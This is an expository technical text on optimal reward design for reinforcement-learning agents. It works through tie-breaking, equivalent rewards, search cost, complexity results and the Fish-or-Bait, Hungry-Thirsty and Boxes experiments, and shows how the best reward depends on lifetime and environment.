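In the strict reading, the rule for ties can also prevent a maximum from existing. Wei and colleagues give an example with two followers, each of which prefers its own goal to the one the leader wants it to reach. A payment of 1 makes the first follower indifferent between the two goals, and a payment of 2 makes the second indifferent. The leader gains 5 if one of them switches and 6 if both do, minus what it offers. Under the optimistic rule, its best plan is to offer 1 to the first follower and nothing to the second, which leaves it with 4. Under the pessimistic rule, the same offer fails because an indifferent follower stays with its own goal. An offer of 1.01 leaves the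 leader with 3.99, and an offer of 1.001 leaves it with 3.999. Any offer above 1 can be lowered slightly and still work, so there is no best offer.

A missing maximum matters little in practice, because the designer can still choose a reward that brings performance as close to the limit as desired. In the softmax example, a gap of 7 already gives 0.999.

### Why there are usually many best rewards

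When an optimal reward exists, it is rarely the only one, as the key bonus showed. Two reward functions are equivalent for a given agent if it behaves the same way under both, and which rewards are equivalent depends on the agent.

A planner that looks H steps ahead and picks the action with the highest score behaves the same after two kinds of change to its rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every score by c. Adding a constant k to every reward adds k(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) to every score, provided the agent's life cannot end within those H steps. Neither change affects which action scores highest.

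For a softmax planner, multiplying the rewards does matter, because it widens the gaps between scores. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

A Q-learner's behaviour also depends on the initial values in its table. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between two actions, left, which gives a reward of 1, and right, which gives a reward of 2. It ignores future rewards, has a learning rate of 0.5 and always takes the action with the higher entry, choosing left if they tie. Both entries start at 1.5. It tries left, and that entry falls to 1.25. It then tries right, whose entry rises to 1.75, and it chooses right, the better action, from then on.

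If we multiply both rewards by 10, the first try of left raises its entry from 1.5 to 5.75, so the agent never tries right. If we then subtract 10 from both, left gives 0 and right gives 10, and the agent finds the better action again. An ideal agent would choose right in all three cases.

If both entries in the table start at 0, multiplying the rewards by a constant has no effect, because every entry grows in proportion, but adding a constant to the rewards still has an effect.

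| Agent | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Adding a constant to all rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that takes the action with the highest score | no effect | no effect |
| Planner that chooses by softmax | changes how often it takes the best action | no effect |
| Q-learner whose entries all start at 0 | no effect | changes what it explores |
| Q-learner whose entries start at other fixed values | changes what it explores | changes what it explores |

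Singh and colleagues searched rewards between −1 and 1, and argued that this range loses little generality because adding a constant to a reward never changes optimal behaviour. However, their agents were Q-learners with short lives, and adding a constant changes how such agents behave while they are still learning, which matters to the designer. The range is still fairly harmless because the agents' Q-values started between −0.001 and 0.001. These values are so close to 0 that shrinking a larger reward to fit the range would hardly affect the agent, unless important differences in reward became as small as the starting values.

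Which rewards are equivalent also depends on the environment. Potential-based shaping, which adds a difference of state potentials to the reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Kusaka and colleagues write the shaped reward for a state s and action b as

r′(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state and the expected value is taken over the next state s′. That average depends on how the environment responds to actions. If the designer computes r′ for one environment and moves the agent to another without recomputing it, r and r′ can lead to different optimal behaviour. An observer who sees only the agent's optimal behaviour in the first environment cannot tell which of the two rewards it has. Kusaka and colleagues prove that observing the agent in sufficiently varied environments removes this ambiguity, up to a constant, if the reward is a weighted sum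 of known features.

### What it costs to test a reward

In the 2009 reading, the direct way to score a reward is to let agents live with it. Singh and colleagues give the procedure as a short piece of pseudocode, which amounts to these steps for a reward r:

1. Fix a learning rate α and an exploration rate ε.
2. Draw an environment from P.
3. Set the agent's table to its starting values.
4. Let the agent live for T steps with reward r, and record its history.
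5. Compute the fitness of that history.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N environments and average the results.

The outer search runs this procedure for every reward in R and every combination of α and ε on a coarse grid, and keeps the reward with the highest score. Step 3 resets the table so that what an agent learns under one reward doesn't affect the score of another.

The costs of the two levels multiply. In the experiment with the food boxes, there were 54,000 rewards, 200 sampled environments and, in one version, lives of 10,000 steps. If every reward is tested in full, the number of steps is

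54,000 × 200 × 10,000 = 1.08 × 10^11

for a single combination of α and ε. A computer that simulates a million steps per second would need 30 hours. With five learning rates and five exploration rates, it would need about a month.

Those 54,000 rewards are a sparse sample of the possibilities. Each reward function consists of seven numbers, one for each possible combination of hunger and box states, so the search tried fewer than five values per number on average. Singh and colleagues chose these values based on earlier experience with the same environments. Trying every multiple of 0.1 from −1 to 1 would give 21 values per number. That makes 21^7, or about 1.8 billion, reward functions, over 30,000 times as many as the search tried.

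One way to save time is to keep training the same agent when the reward changes. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between adjusting the reward and training the policy for a limited number of steps. They argue that training to the end under an early reward would waste effort because that reward is still a poor guide to the designer's measure. This can save a lot of time, but the result then depends partly on earlier rewards, as it does in the program of Usaratniwart and colleagues.

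Another way is to spend fewer trials on rewards that look poor. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one language model solves programming problems and a second one audits the solutions. The designer's measure ranks a correct answer highest and an error that the auditor misses lowest. The training rewards come from a fixed set of reward profiles. Agarwal and colleagues treat the link from rewards to results as a black box and search the set with a bandit algorithm, which uses the results of noisy trials to decide which profiles to try more often.

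### What recent theory proves

Designers can also improve a reward step by step, either by following a gradient, as Dabney and Barto (2010) do in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, or by evolving rewards in a population of agents, as in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024). Most of the recent theory concerns gradients, and it usually proves only that a method reaches a stationary point, where no small change to the outer choice improves the result to first order. That point may be the best solution, or it may be a poor one that every small change makes worse.

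Wei and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their payments. They assume that rewards and payments are bounded, that the cost function is smooth, and that each follower's policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Their measure of the distance from a stationary point is then at most a constant times √ξ + √(1/(ξK)), where K is the number of iterations and ξ is the step size. With the best choice of ξ, this bound is of order K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations.

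Their example with two followers shows that a stationary point may be worth little to the leader. Under the optimistic rule, the example has four stationary points, which give the leader 0, 3, 3 and 4. At the one worth 0, the leader offers nothing, because a small offer would cost money without changing anyone's behaviour. They found the same problem when they ran their algorithm on two simulated robots in a grid. From three starting points, it settled on solutions worth 0.07, 1.75 and 8.94 to the leader. The best result came from a run that started with policies already chosen to suit the leader.

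Saxena and Aggarwal prove a similar guarantee for an agent that does not find the exact optimum. It is hard to work out how a small change in the reward alters the outcome of a long training run, so they replace each reward during training with a random one that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, the agent receives either 2 or −2 at each step, and a reward of 0.5 becomes a 62.5% chance of 2 and a 37.5% chance of −2. The reward function then affects training only through these known probabilities, so a standard formula gives the gradient without tracing every update.

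To reach a tolerance of δ at both levels, the method needs on the order of δ^(−8) training steps, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving δ multiplies the bound by 256. Saxena and Aggarwal point out that this does not rule out faster methods. The proof also requires several conditions, including rewards that vary smoothly with the designer's settings, a simulator that can return to earlier states, and a policy class flexible enough to come near the optimum. The random rewards also make learning noisier. Under the 2009 definition, an agent that learns from random rewards is a different agent from one that receives its rewards directly, so the best reward for one may not be the best for the other.

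Some versions of the problem are hard for any method. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) proves that choosing the best bonuses under a fixed budget is NP-hard, even for an agent that plans optimally, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the problem's size unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. To see why, suppose each favour i costs the agent c_i and earns the designer v_i. Choosing which favours to pay for within the budget is then the knapsack problem. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) finds NP-complete cases when the designer knows only that the agent's own reward is one of a finite set.

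These hardness results depend on a budget or on an agent with a reward of its own. The optimal reward problem has neither, so the results do not show that it is hard. However, no search method can be efficient for every agent in the 2009 reading, which allows any program that uses a reward. An agent could perform well under exactly one of 54,000 reward functions and equally badly under all the others. A designer who can observe only fitness would learn from each failed trial only that one candidate is wrong, and would need about 27,000 trials on average to find the right one. Any faster search has to rely on some regularity in how the agent responds to rewards, such as similar rewards leading to similar behavior.

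## How does the optimal reward change with the length of the agent's life?

Suppose an agent can live on either of two foods. The easy one adds 1 to its fitness at every step, from the start. The hard one adds 3 per step, but only after the agent has spent 10 steps learning to get it, and it earns nothing during those steps. Over a life of T steps, the easy food yields T and the hard food yields 3(T − 10). The hard food is better if

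3(T − 10) > T, that is, if T > 15

If the agent will live for 12 steps, the designer should reward the easy food, which yields 12 instead of 6. If it will live for 20 steps, the designer should reward the hard food, which yields 30 instead of 20.

More generally, let the easy food pay a per step, let the hard food pay b per step, and let learning take L steps. The hard food is then better in any life longer than

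T* = bL / (b − a)

This break-even point always comes later than L, because the agent has to make up for the food it missed while learning. An agent that lives for 13 steps has time to learn to get the hard food but not to make up for what it missed. The break-even point also depends on the reward, which affects how long learning takes. If a poorly chosen reward doubles the learning time to 20 steps, the break-even point rises from 15 to 30.

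If the designer doesn't know exactly how long the agent will live, the average lifespan is enough to choose the reward, as long as every life is longer than L. Suppose half the agents live for 12 steps and half for 40. The average is 26 steps, which is above the threshold of 15, so the designer should reward the hard food. It yields 48 on average, versus 26 for the easy food, although the short-lived agents get only 6 instead of 12.

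### The Fish-or-Bait experiment

Sorg studied this trade-off in a simulation called Fish-or-Bait. The agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with barriers it has to walk around. There is an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and of fish in the bottom right corner. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions, pick up a worm or eat. It can eat a worm in the worm corner, but to eat a fish it has to bring a worm as bait, and it can carry only one worm at a time. If it eats on the way to the fish, it eats the bait.

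Each worm adds 0.04 to the agent's fitness and each fish adds 1, so a fish is worth 25 worms. The agent observes its position, whether it is carrying a worm, and whether it has just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing. It is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.1, and every entry in its Q-table starts at 0.

A reward function in this experiment consists of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm and one for all other steps. The search grid has 39 values for each number, or 59,319 combinations. Sorg looked for the best combination at each of 50 horizons, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, and averaged each result over 200 runs.

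He compared it with the fitness-based reward shifted by a constant c, which gives 1 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c otherwise. He used the best c for each horizon to make the comparison fair, as in the box experiment.

The optimal reward did better than the best shifted reward at every horizon, though only slightly at horizons up to 25,000 steps. Agents with the optimal reward got almost all their fitness from worms at those horizons, and from fish at horizons of 26,000 steps or more. With the best shifted reward, agents did not switch to fish until the horizon reached about 40,000 steps. Beyond that, the optimal reward's lead stayed at about 450.

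To see what happened at the switch, Sorg followed two agents, one with the reward found for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and one with the reward found for 26,000. The first soon found the worms and stayed there. The second needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, but then gained fitness faster and had overtaken the first by step 26,000.

These figures fit the break-even formula well. With L = 12,000 and T* = 26,000, the formula implies that fishing yields 26/14, or about 1.86, times as much fitness per step as eating worms. An agent that ate a worm at every step would gain 0.04 per step, so fishing would yield about 0.074, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. At these rates, a break-even point of 40,000 steps implies that agents with the shifted reward needed about 18,500 steps to learn to fish. The extra 6,500 steps would lower their fitness by about 480, close to the lead of 450 that Sorg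 measured. This estimate is rough because it assumes that agents gain no fitness while learning and then fish at a constant rate.

The agent learns to fish more slowly under the shifted reward because a worm always earns it 0.04 more than an ordinary step, a distraction the designer can reduce but not remove. When the agent's life is about 40,000 steps long, the reward for a worm under the best shift changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Since the agent's table starts at 0, a negative reward makes the agent keep trying other actions instead of settling on eating worms.

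### When a better reward helps most

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), lists short lifetimes among three kinds of problem where searching for rewards should be particularly useful. Its experiments used a 6 by 6 grid where a Q-learner had to find food and water. W. Langdon, who compiled a bibliography of the field, notes that the gains look slight in the static case but larger when agents live only a short time.

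In Fish-or-Bait, the gain was also small in the shortest lives, because the agent could not learn to fish in time to profit from it under any reward. The gain grew between 26,000 and 40,000 steps, when agents with the optimal reward already fished and agents with the shifted reward still ate worms. By the rough estimate above, an agent with the shifted reward has a fitness of about 1,600 at 40,000 steps, so a gain of 450 is more than a quarter of its total. The gain then stays constant, so its share of the total shrinks as lives get longer, and over an endless life it would add nothing to the average fitness per step. For this purpose, a life is short if it is not much longer than the time the agent needs to learn.

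Singh and colleagues give the same explanation for their box experiment, in which agents lived for 10,000 steps, or 20,000 when food came only in the second half. These lives were generally too short for Q-learning to reach the best policy. Fitness over a whole life usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach.

### Why the designer may penalise the best food

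The optimal reward in Fish-or-Bait takes three different forms, depending on the horizon:

| Length of life | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | Main source of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 12,000 steps | slightly positive | zero | worms |
| about 12,000 to 25,000 steps | strongly positive | strongly negative | worms |
| 26,000 steps or more | strongly negative | strongly positive | fish |

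In the shortest lives, the agent has no time to learn to fish, so rewarding it for eating fish would be pointless and penalizing it for eating worms would be unnecessary. In the longest lives, the penalty for eating worms stops the agent from eating its bait on the way to the fish.

In the middle range, the optimal reward penalises the agent for eating a fish, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. In a life of 20,000 steps, an agent that eats worms throughout can reach a fitness of about 800. An agent that spends 12,000 steps learning to fish has 8,000 left, which at 0.074 per step would add about 590 to its fitness. A single fish caught by chance would still raise the agent's fitness by 1. But the penalty keeps the agent eating worms, whereas a high reward for that fish would make its table begin to favour the steps that led to the catch, and the agent would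 start learning a skill it has too little time to benefit from.

Every shifted version of the fitness-based reward gives 0.96 more for a fish than for a worm. For lifetimes in the middle range, the optimal reward gives more for a worm than for a fish. It therefore isn't just a more accurate measure of the designer's preferences, and an observer who treated it as one would wrongly conclude that the designer preferred worms to fish.

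Such a reward is good only for about the lifetime it was designed for. If an agent with the reward for 20,000 steps lives for 50,000, it keeps eating worms and reaches a fitness of about 2,000, while a fishing agent would reach about 2,800. An error of a thousand steps reduces fitness very little, even between 25,000 and 26,000 steps, where the signs of the rewards flip, because fishing and eating worms yield almost the same fitness there.

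*Learning Not to Learn* (2020) finds similar jumps in a more general setting. It examines how much of an agent's behaviour should be fixed from birth and how much learned, depending on the agent's lifetime, the task's difficulty and how much tasks vary. Fixed behaviour is best if the tasks are similar enough or if learning takes too long. The best strategy depends on lifetime in a highly nonlinear way and may change abruptly.

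### The effect of random exploration

Sorg also found that the designer should switch from worms to fish later as the exploration rate ε, which sets how often the agent acts at random, increases, because random actions interfere more with fishing than with eating worms. After a random move, an agent in the worm corner is at most a step or two from its next meal, while an agent on its way to the fish may have eaten its bait and have to start again.

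Suppose the trip takes ten steps and a random action is equally likely to be any of the six. The agent eats its bait by accident with probability ε/6 at each step, so the bait survives the trip with probability (1 − ε/6)^10. This is 85% at ε = 0.1 but only 42% at ε = 0.5. A higher ε therefore makes fishing take longer to learn and yield less once the agent has learned it. In the break-even formula, L rises and b falls, and both changes increase T*.

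### Where the time limit belongs

The agent in Fish-or-Bait has no information about how long it will live, so with a given reward it behaves the same way during its first 10,000 steps whether it lives for 10,000 or 50,000. The horizon only determines how much of its behaviour counts toward fitness.

The horizon T can be made part of either the fitness function or the environment. In the first case, fitness is the sum of f_t from step 1 to step T, where f_t is the value of the food eaten at step t. In the second case, fitness is the sum over an endless life, but after step T the environment moves the agent to a state that has no food and no exit. Every f_t after step T is then 0, so the two sums are equal and the same reward functions are optimal. Sorg concludes from the experiment that the optimal reward depends on both the designer's fitness function and the environment.

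This equivalence holds because a Q-learner cannot predict a state it has never visited. A planner with a correct model of the environment could predict the end and might change its behaviour beforehand, so the two versions could have different optimal rewards for such an agent.

The break-even point also depends on whether fitness includes performance during learning. Suppose fitness in the first example were only the food eaten at the last step, much as in the recent papers that score only the trained policy. Poor performance during learning would then not lower fitness, and the hard food would be better in any life longer than 10 steps, rather than 15. In Fish-or-Bait, the switch would happen soon after 12,000 steps, and the range in which the designer penalises fish would almost disappear.

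### Rewards learned for a whole lifetime

Sorg's search was practical because each reward function consisted of only three numbers. When the reward function is a neural network with thousands of weights, designers need a more efficient method, such as gradient ascent. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh used gradient ascent to adjust the reward, but only to improve the return from single episodes of a single task. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to lifetime return.

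Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, a network with a memory, that takes in the agent's entire history and produces the next reward. The agent learns only from these rewards. The program calculates how a small change in the reward network's weights would have altered the agent's last five policy updates, then shifts the weights in the direction that should raise the lifetime return. Tracing the effect through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so a second network estimates the return from the rest of the agent's life.

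One of their tasks is a choice between three objects, A, B and C, over a life of 50 episodes. Each object's value stays fixed for life, but the agent does not know it at birth. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. If life lasted only one episode, C would be the best choice, since it is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0. In a longer life, the agent can try A and C once each and then always choose the better one. From the third episode on, it earns the expected value of the better object, about 0.396 per episode. Ignoring discounting, this plan earns more on average than always choosing C in any life of four or more episodes. Over 50 episodes it earns about 19.3, compared with 12.5.

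The learned reward led agents to behave in nearly this way. It encouraged them to visit A and C in the first few episodes and the better of the two after that, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. When Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network to improve the episode return instead of the lifetime return, the rewards worked less well on this task and on two of the three others. An episode spent on A often ends with a negative value, which lowers the episode return, but the lifetime return also includes the benefit of knowing what A is worth.

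Because the network takes in the agent's history, its rewards can change over the agent's life, unlike the three fixed numbers in Fish-or-Bait. In a task with a hidden goal, the network rewarded agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. When objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes in a 1,000-episode life, the rewards for the better object turned negative a few episodes before each swap. This made the agents' choices more random, so they adapted faster to the swap.

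These tasks were small grid worlds, each with a single fixed lifetime, so the experiments show that counting the whole life helps, but not how the learned reward would change with the length of that life. The learned reward also worked for agents whose controls had been reversed and for Q-learners, a different kind of learner from the one Zheng and colleagues had trained it with. But under unchanged conditions, RL², a method that trains a policy network across many lives, did better than the learned reward. Its agents start life already knowing how to move around, while an agent with a learned reward starts from a random policy.

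The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the 2018 method with Sorg's earlier gradient method and later work, such as a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues that learns how heavily to weight additional rewards. Other researchers keep a return that spans episodes but train the policy directly. *MAGE* (2026) trains language agents this way, rewarding each episode by its improvement over the previous one. Over a life, these improvements add up to the score of the last episode, so the method favours agents that do well in the last episode over agents that do well in earlier ones.

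In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched for the agent's whole learning rule instead of its reward. They gave the rule two facts the agent in Fish-or-Bait lacks: how long training will last and how much has passed. In grid worlds not used in the search, agents with this information finished with higher returns at every training length tested. When training was longer, the rule kept the agents' choices random for longer. Agents with more time ahead of them typically did worse at a given step than agents with less, and overtook them later, much as the fishing agent overtook the one that ate worms. However, the search scored only the final policy, so it did not penalize a slow start.

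The search method made a large difference. The rules that adapted to the length of training came from evolution strategies, which try random variations of a rule, train agents to the end with each one, and move the rule toward the variations that did best. A gradient method that accounted for only a limited number of future updates produced lower returns at every length, and its rules showed no consistent sign of adapting. Zheng and colleagues also follow the gradient through only a few updates, and they found that the second network's estimate of the remaining return was crucial for learning rewards whose benefits extend across episodes.

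## How does the optimal reward change with the environments the agent may face?

Singh and colleagues expected an optimal reward to capture what all the environments share, such as the existence of food, and the agent's learned values to capture the particulars of its own environment, such as which corner the food is in. The agent is also the same in every environment, so the reward should reflect its strengths and weaknesses.

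Two experiments, Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, tested this hypothesis. In both, a Q-learning agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid of four rooms, separated by barriers with gaps it can pass through.

### Hungry-Thirsty

In Hungry-Thirsty, food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's whole life. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible arrangements. The agent can move, eat or drink. A meal ends its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. A drink ends its thirst for about ten steps on average, because the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

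The agent knows its position and whether it is hungry or thirsty. The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function consists of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1, in lives of 75,000 steps. The best combination was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the first row matters most for its behaviour toward water. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, a difference Singh and colleagues call the thirst penalty. In the second row, a meal earns more if the agent is thirsty right afterwards, but the agent cannot control this because thirst returns with probability 0.1 whatever it does. It can therefore expect about 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 from each meal.

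A fitness-based reward depends only on hunger, so its thirst penalty is zero. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty. Fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value gave any advantage.

Without a penalty for thirst, the agent can learn that water is useful only after the value of a meal has spread back through its table from the food to the water. With a penalty, a drink raises the reward at once, whichever corner the water is in. But if the penalty is too large, the agent has little reason to leave the water. At the best setting, a meal gives about 0.56 more reward than a hungry step without thirst, which offsets the penalty for 14 thirsty steps. If the penalty were 0.4, a meal would offset fewer than two, and a trip to the food might not be worth the thirst on the way back. Some reward functions kept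 agents free of thirst for much more of their lives than the best one, but those agents ate too rarely.

The learned values captured the rest. Singh and colleagues show the policy of one agent that had learned to walk up and down the corridor between its own food and water. Its policy was mostly random in the two rooms it seldom visited.

This experiment could not fully test the hypothesis, because the reward functions had no access to the agent's position, so they could not encode the location of the food. Niekum (2010) removed this restriction in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. Niekum searched for reward functions using genetic programming, which breeds small programs and keeps those that perform best. Here, the programs were reward functions, and the best were those whose agents ate most across the possible arrangements. With access to only hunger and thirst,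 the evolved reward beat the best of the 3,240, since the search was not limited to a grid of values. Adding the agent's position improved fitness only slightly.

The hypothesis predicts this. When the food may be in any corner, a fixed bonus for one place leads the agent towards food in some arrangements and away from it in others. A reward based on position can still help a little, for instance by favouring corners over the middle of the grid. Niekum also gave the reward functions access to two or four random numbers unrelated to the task. This slowed the search only a little, which suggests that it learned to ignore them.

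### Boxes

In the Boxes experiment, a closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step and then contains food again. The agent is satiated for one step after each meal and hungry otherwise.

Singh and colleagues ran this experiment in two versions. In the constant version, the boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the delayed version, a life lasts 20,000 steps, and there is no food at all until step 10,000. The search found these rewards:

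| Situation | Constant food: best reward | Constant food: best fitness-based | Delayed food: best reward | Delayed food: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
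| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both versions, the best reward gives a hungry agent more when a box is half-open than at other times, so it rewards opening boxes. It also gives more for a meal when both boxes are open, which favours using both. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes, while those with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close and opened it again.

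Running back and forth is worthwhile because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, while the walk to the other box averages fewer than ten steps across the six arrangements. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that the walk would be shorter on average. It is shorter in most arrangements, but not all.

In the delayed version, there is nothing to eat for the first 10,000 steps, but the best reward still encourages the agent to open boxes. Under the fitness-based reward, every step in this period earns −0.01, so all the values that the agent keeps updating drift toward −1 and it learns no preference for the boxes. Under the best reward, a step with a half-open box earns −0.01 instead of −0.05. The reward doesn't otherwise differ between steps during this period, so even this small difference teaches the agent where the boxes are and how to open them. Once food appears,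 the agent only has to learn to eat right after opening a box. Its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000, while agents with the fitness-based reward start slowly and speed up as they learn.

A temporary incentive might not have lasted long enough. If the designer had instead raised the starting values for opening boxes, their effect would have faded as the agent learned. At a learning rate of 0.1, an entry's starting value has a direct weight of 0.9^50, or about half a percent, after 50 updates. Singh and colleagues make the same point about potential-based shaping, which is equivalent to a choice of starting values. A reward for opening boxes, by contrast, is as strong at step 10,000 as at step 1.

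Because the search was so coarse, the exact numbers in the table deserve less weight than the pattern.

In the delayed version, the agent spends half its life playing with empty boxes, apparently for the sake of playing. Singh and colleagues conclude that such intrinsic motivation differs from ordinary, extrinsic motivation only in degree. Eating leads to fitness directly and opening boxes leads to it indirectly, but the search assigns reward to both because they lead to fitness.

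### Narrow, wide and shifting distributions

A reward for a single environment can contain the solution to that environment. Suppose an agent lives for 40 steps in a room with food in one of its four corners. It needs five steps to walk to a corner and check it, and once it finds the food, it gains 1 per step for the rest of its life. The food is in the north-east corner with probability p and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other three. The designer has three candidates, and we assume that the agent does what each one encourages:

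| The agent earns reward for | Fitness if the food is in the north-east | Average fitness if it is elsewhere | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| standing in the north-east corner | 35 | 0 | 35p |
| visiting new corners in any order until it finds food, then eating | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| the same, with a larger bonus for the north-east corner | 35 | 25 | 25 + 10p |

If the food is equally likely to be in any corner, p is 0.25. The first reward then has an expected fitness of only 8.75, and the other two tie at 27.5. The first reward is better than the second only if p is above 27.5/35, or about 0.79. The third is at least as good as either of them for any p from 0.25 to 1. It encodes where food usually is, and the agent still has to find out where the food is this time.

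At p = 1, the first and third rewards both score 35, so a designer who searches in this one environment cannot tell them apart. If the food later moves to another corner, the first reward yields 0 and the third yields 25. Testing candidate rewards in several environments would reveal this difference before the agent had to rely on one of them.

Using one reward for many environments has a cost. Let J_i(r) be the expected fitness of reward r in environment i, which has probability p_i. Then

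max_r Σ_i p_i J_i(r) ≤ Σ_i p_i max_r J_i(r)

The left side is the best result with a single reward for all environments. The right side is the result if the designer could choose the reward after seeing the environment. In the example with p = 0.25, the two sides are 27.5 and 35. The difference of 7.5 is the fitness the agent loses by having to find the food itself.

The designer may also search under one distribution, P, while the agent ends up living under another, Q. Suppose fitness always lies between 0 and M, and let d = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no environment in common. The expected fitness of any reward then changes by at most Md when P changes to Q. Call the optimal rewards for the two distributions r_P and r_Q. Under P, r_P is at least as good as r_Q. The change to Q can lower the expected fitness of r_P by at most Md and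 raise that of r_Q by at most Md, so

J_Q(r_Q) − J_Q(r_P) ≤ 2Md

In the example, M is 35. If the designer searches with p = 1 but the true value is 0.9, then d = 0.1 and the loss is at most 7. A designer who picked the first reward would get 31.5 instead of the 34 from the third, a loss of 2.5. A slight change in the distribution can therefore cause only a slight loss, however specialised the reward is, but the bound does not rule out a large loss when the change is large.

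### Habituation and comparison

Environments can also change during an agent's life, as in the delayed version of Boxes. Niekum and colleagues expected reward search to be particularly useful in such cases, and when an agent may face many different environments. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used the optimal reward framework to ask which environments favour two features of human motivation. The first is habituation, in which people get used to an improvement in their lives and soon enjoy it less. The second is comparison with a standard, such as an income they hope to reach. Both can make people unhappy, so it is puzzling that they evolved.

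Dubey and colleagues gave Q-learners a reward with three parts:

f = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q(s, a)) + w₃ (r − ρ)

Here r is the fitness the agent gains at that step. The second part, for habituation, subtracts what the agent already expects the action to yield. The third part, for comparison, subtracts a fixed aspiration level ρ. Dubey and colleagues tried all weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and a range of aspiration levels, and scored each reward by average fitness over 100 environments. The environments were grids with walls, harmful squares, traps and one square with food, and each step on the food added 1 to fitness.

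They repeated the search in four kinds of world. The small grid has 7 by 7 squares and the large one 13 by 13. In some worlds, the agent can stay on the food once it has found it. In others, it lands on a random square after each meal and has to find its way back. The table gives the average fitness of the best reward of each type:

| World | Length of life | Fitness only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
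|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, agent can stay on the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small, agent moved after each meal | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small, food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large, agent moved after each meal | 12,500 | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helped in all four worlds. With an aspiration level of 0.9, the comparison term is 0.1 on the food and −0.9 on an empty square. Subtracting the aspiration level, like subtracting any constant from the fitness-based reward, encourages the agent to try new squares, as it did in Boxes. The large gains in the table are relative to the plain fitness-based reward, not to its best shifted version.

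The best aspiration level depended on how much food the world offered. It was 0.9 where the agent could stay on the food and averaged 0.84 per step, and 0.05 where the agent had to return after each meal and averaged 0.06. In the large world, it was 0.01 for agents with both habituation and comparison, which also averaged about 0.01. So in these worlds the best aspiration level was roughly what a competent agent could expect to get per step. In the world with moving food, however, the best level was again 0.9, although the agents averaged less than 0.6. They could still get 1 per step whenever they found the food, so a high aspiration level helped by making them search for it.

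Habituation helped most when the food moved. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1 has sat on the food for a long time. Under the plain reward, the value of staying there approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the food disappears, each further step on the empty square lowers this value by a tenth of a percent, so it takes about 690 steps to halve. With comparison at ρ = 0.95, the value of staying is 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, and after the food disappears it takes about 51 steps to fall to 0, the value of an action the agent has never tried. With habituation as well, and both weights equal to 1, the value settles where Q = (1 − Q) + 0.05 + 0.99Q, which gives 1.04, and it falls to 0 about seven steps after the food disappears.

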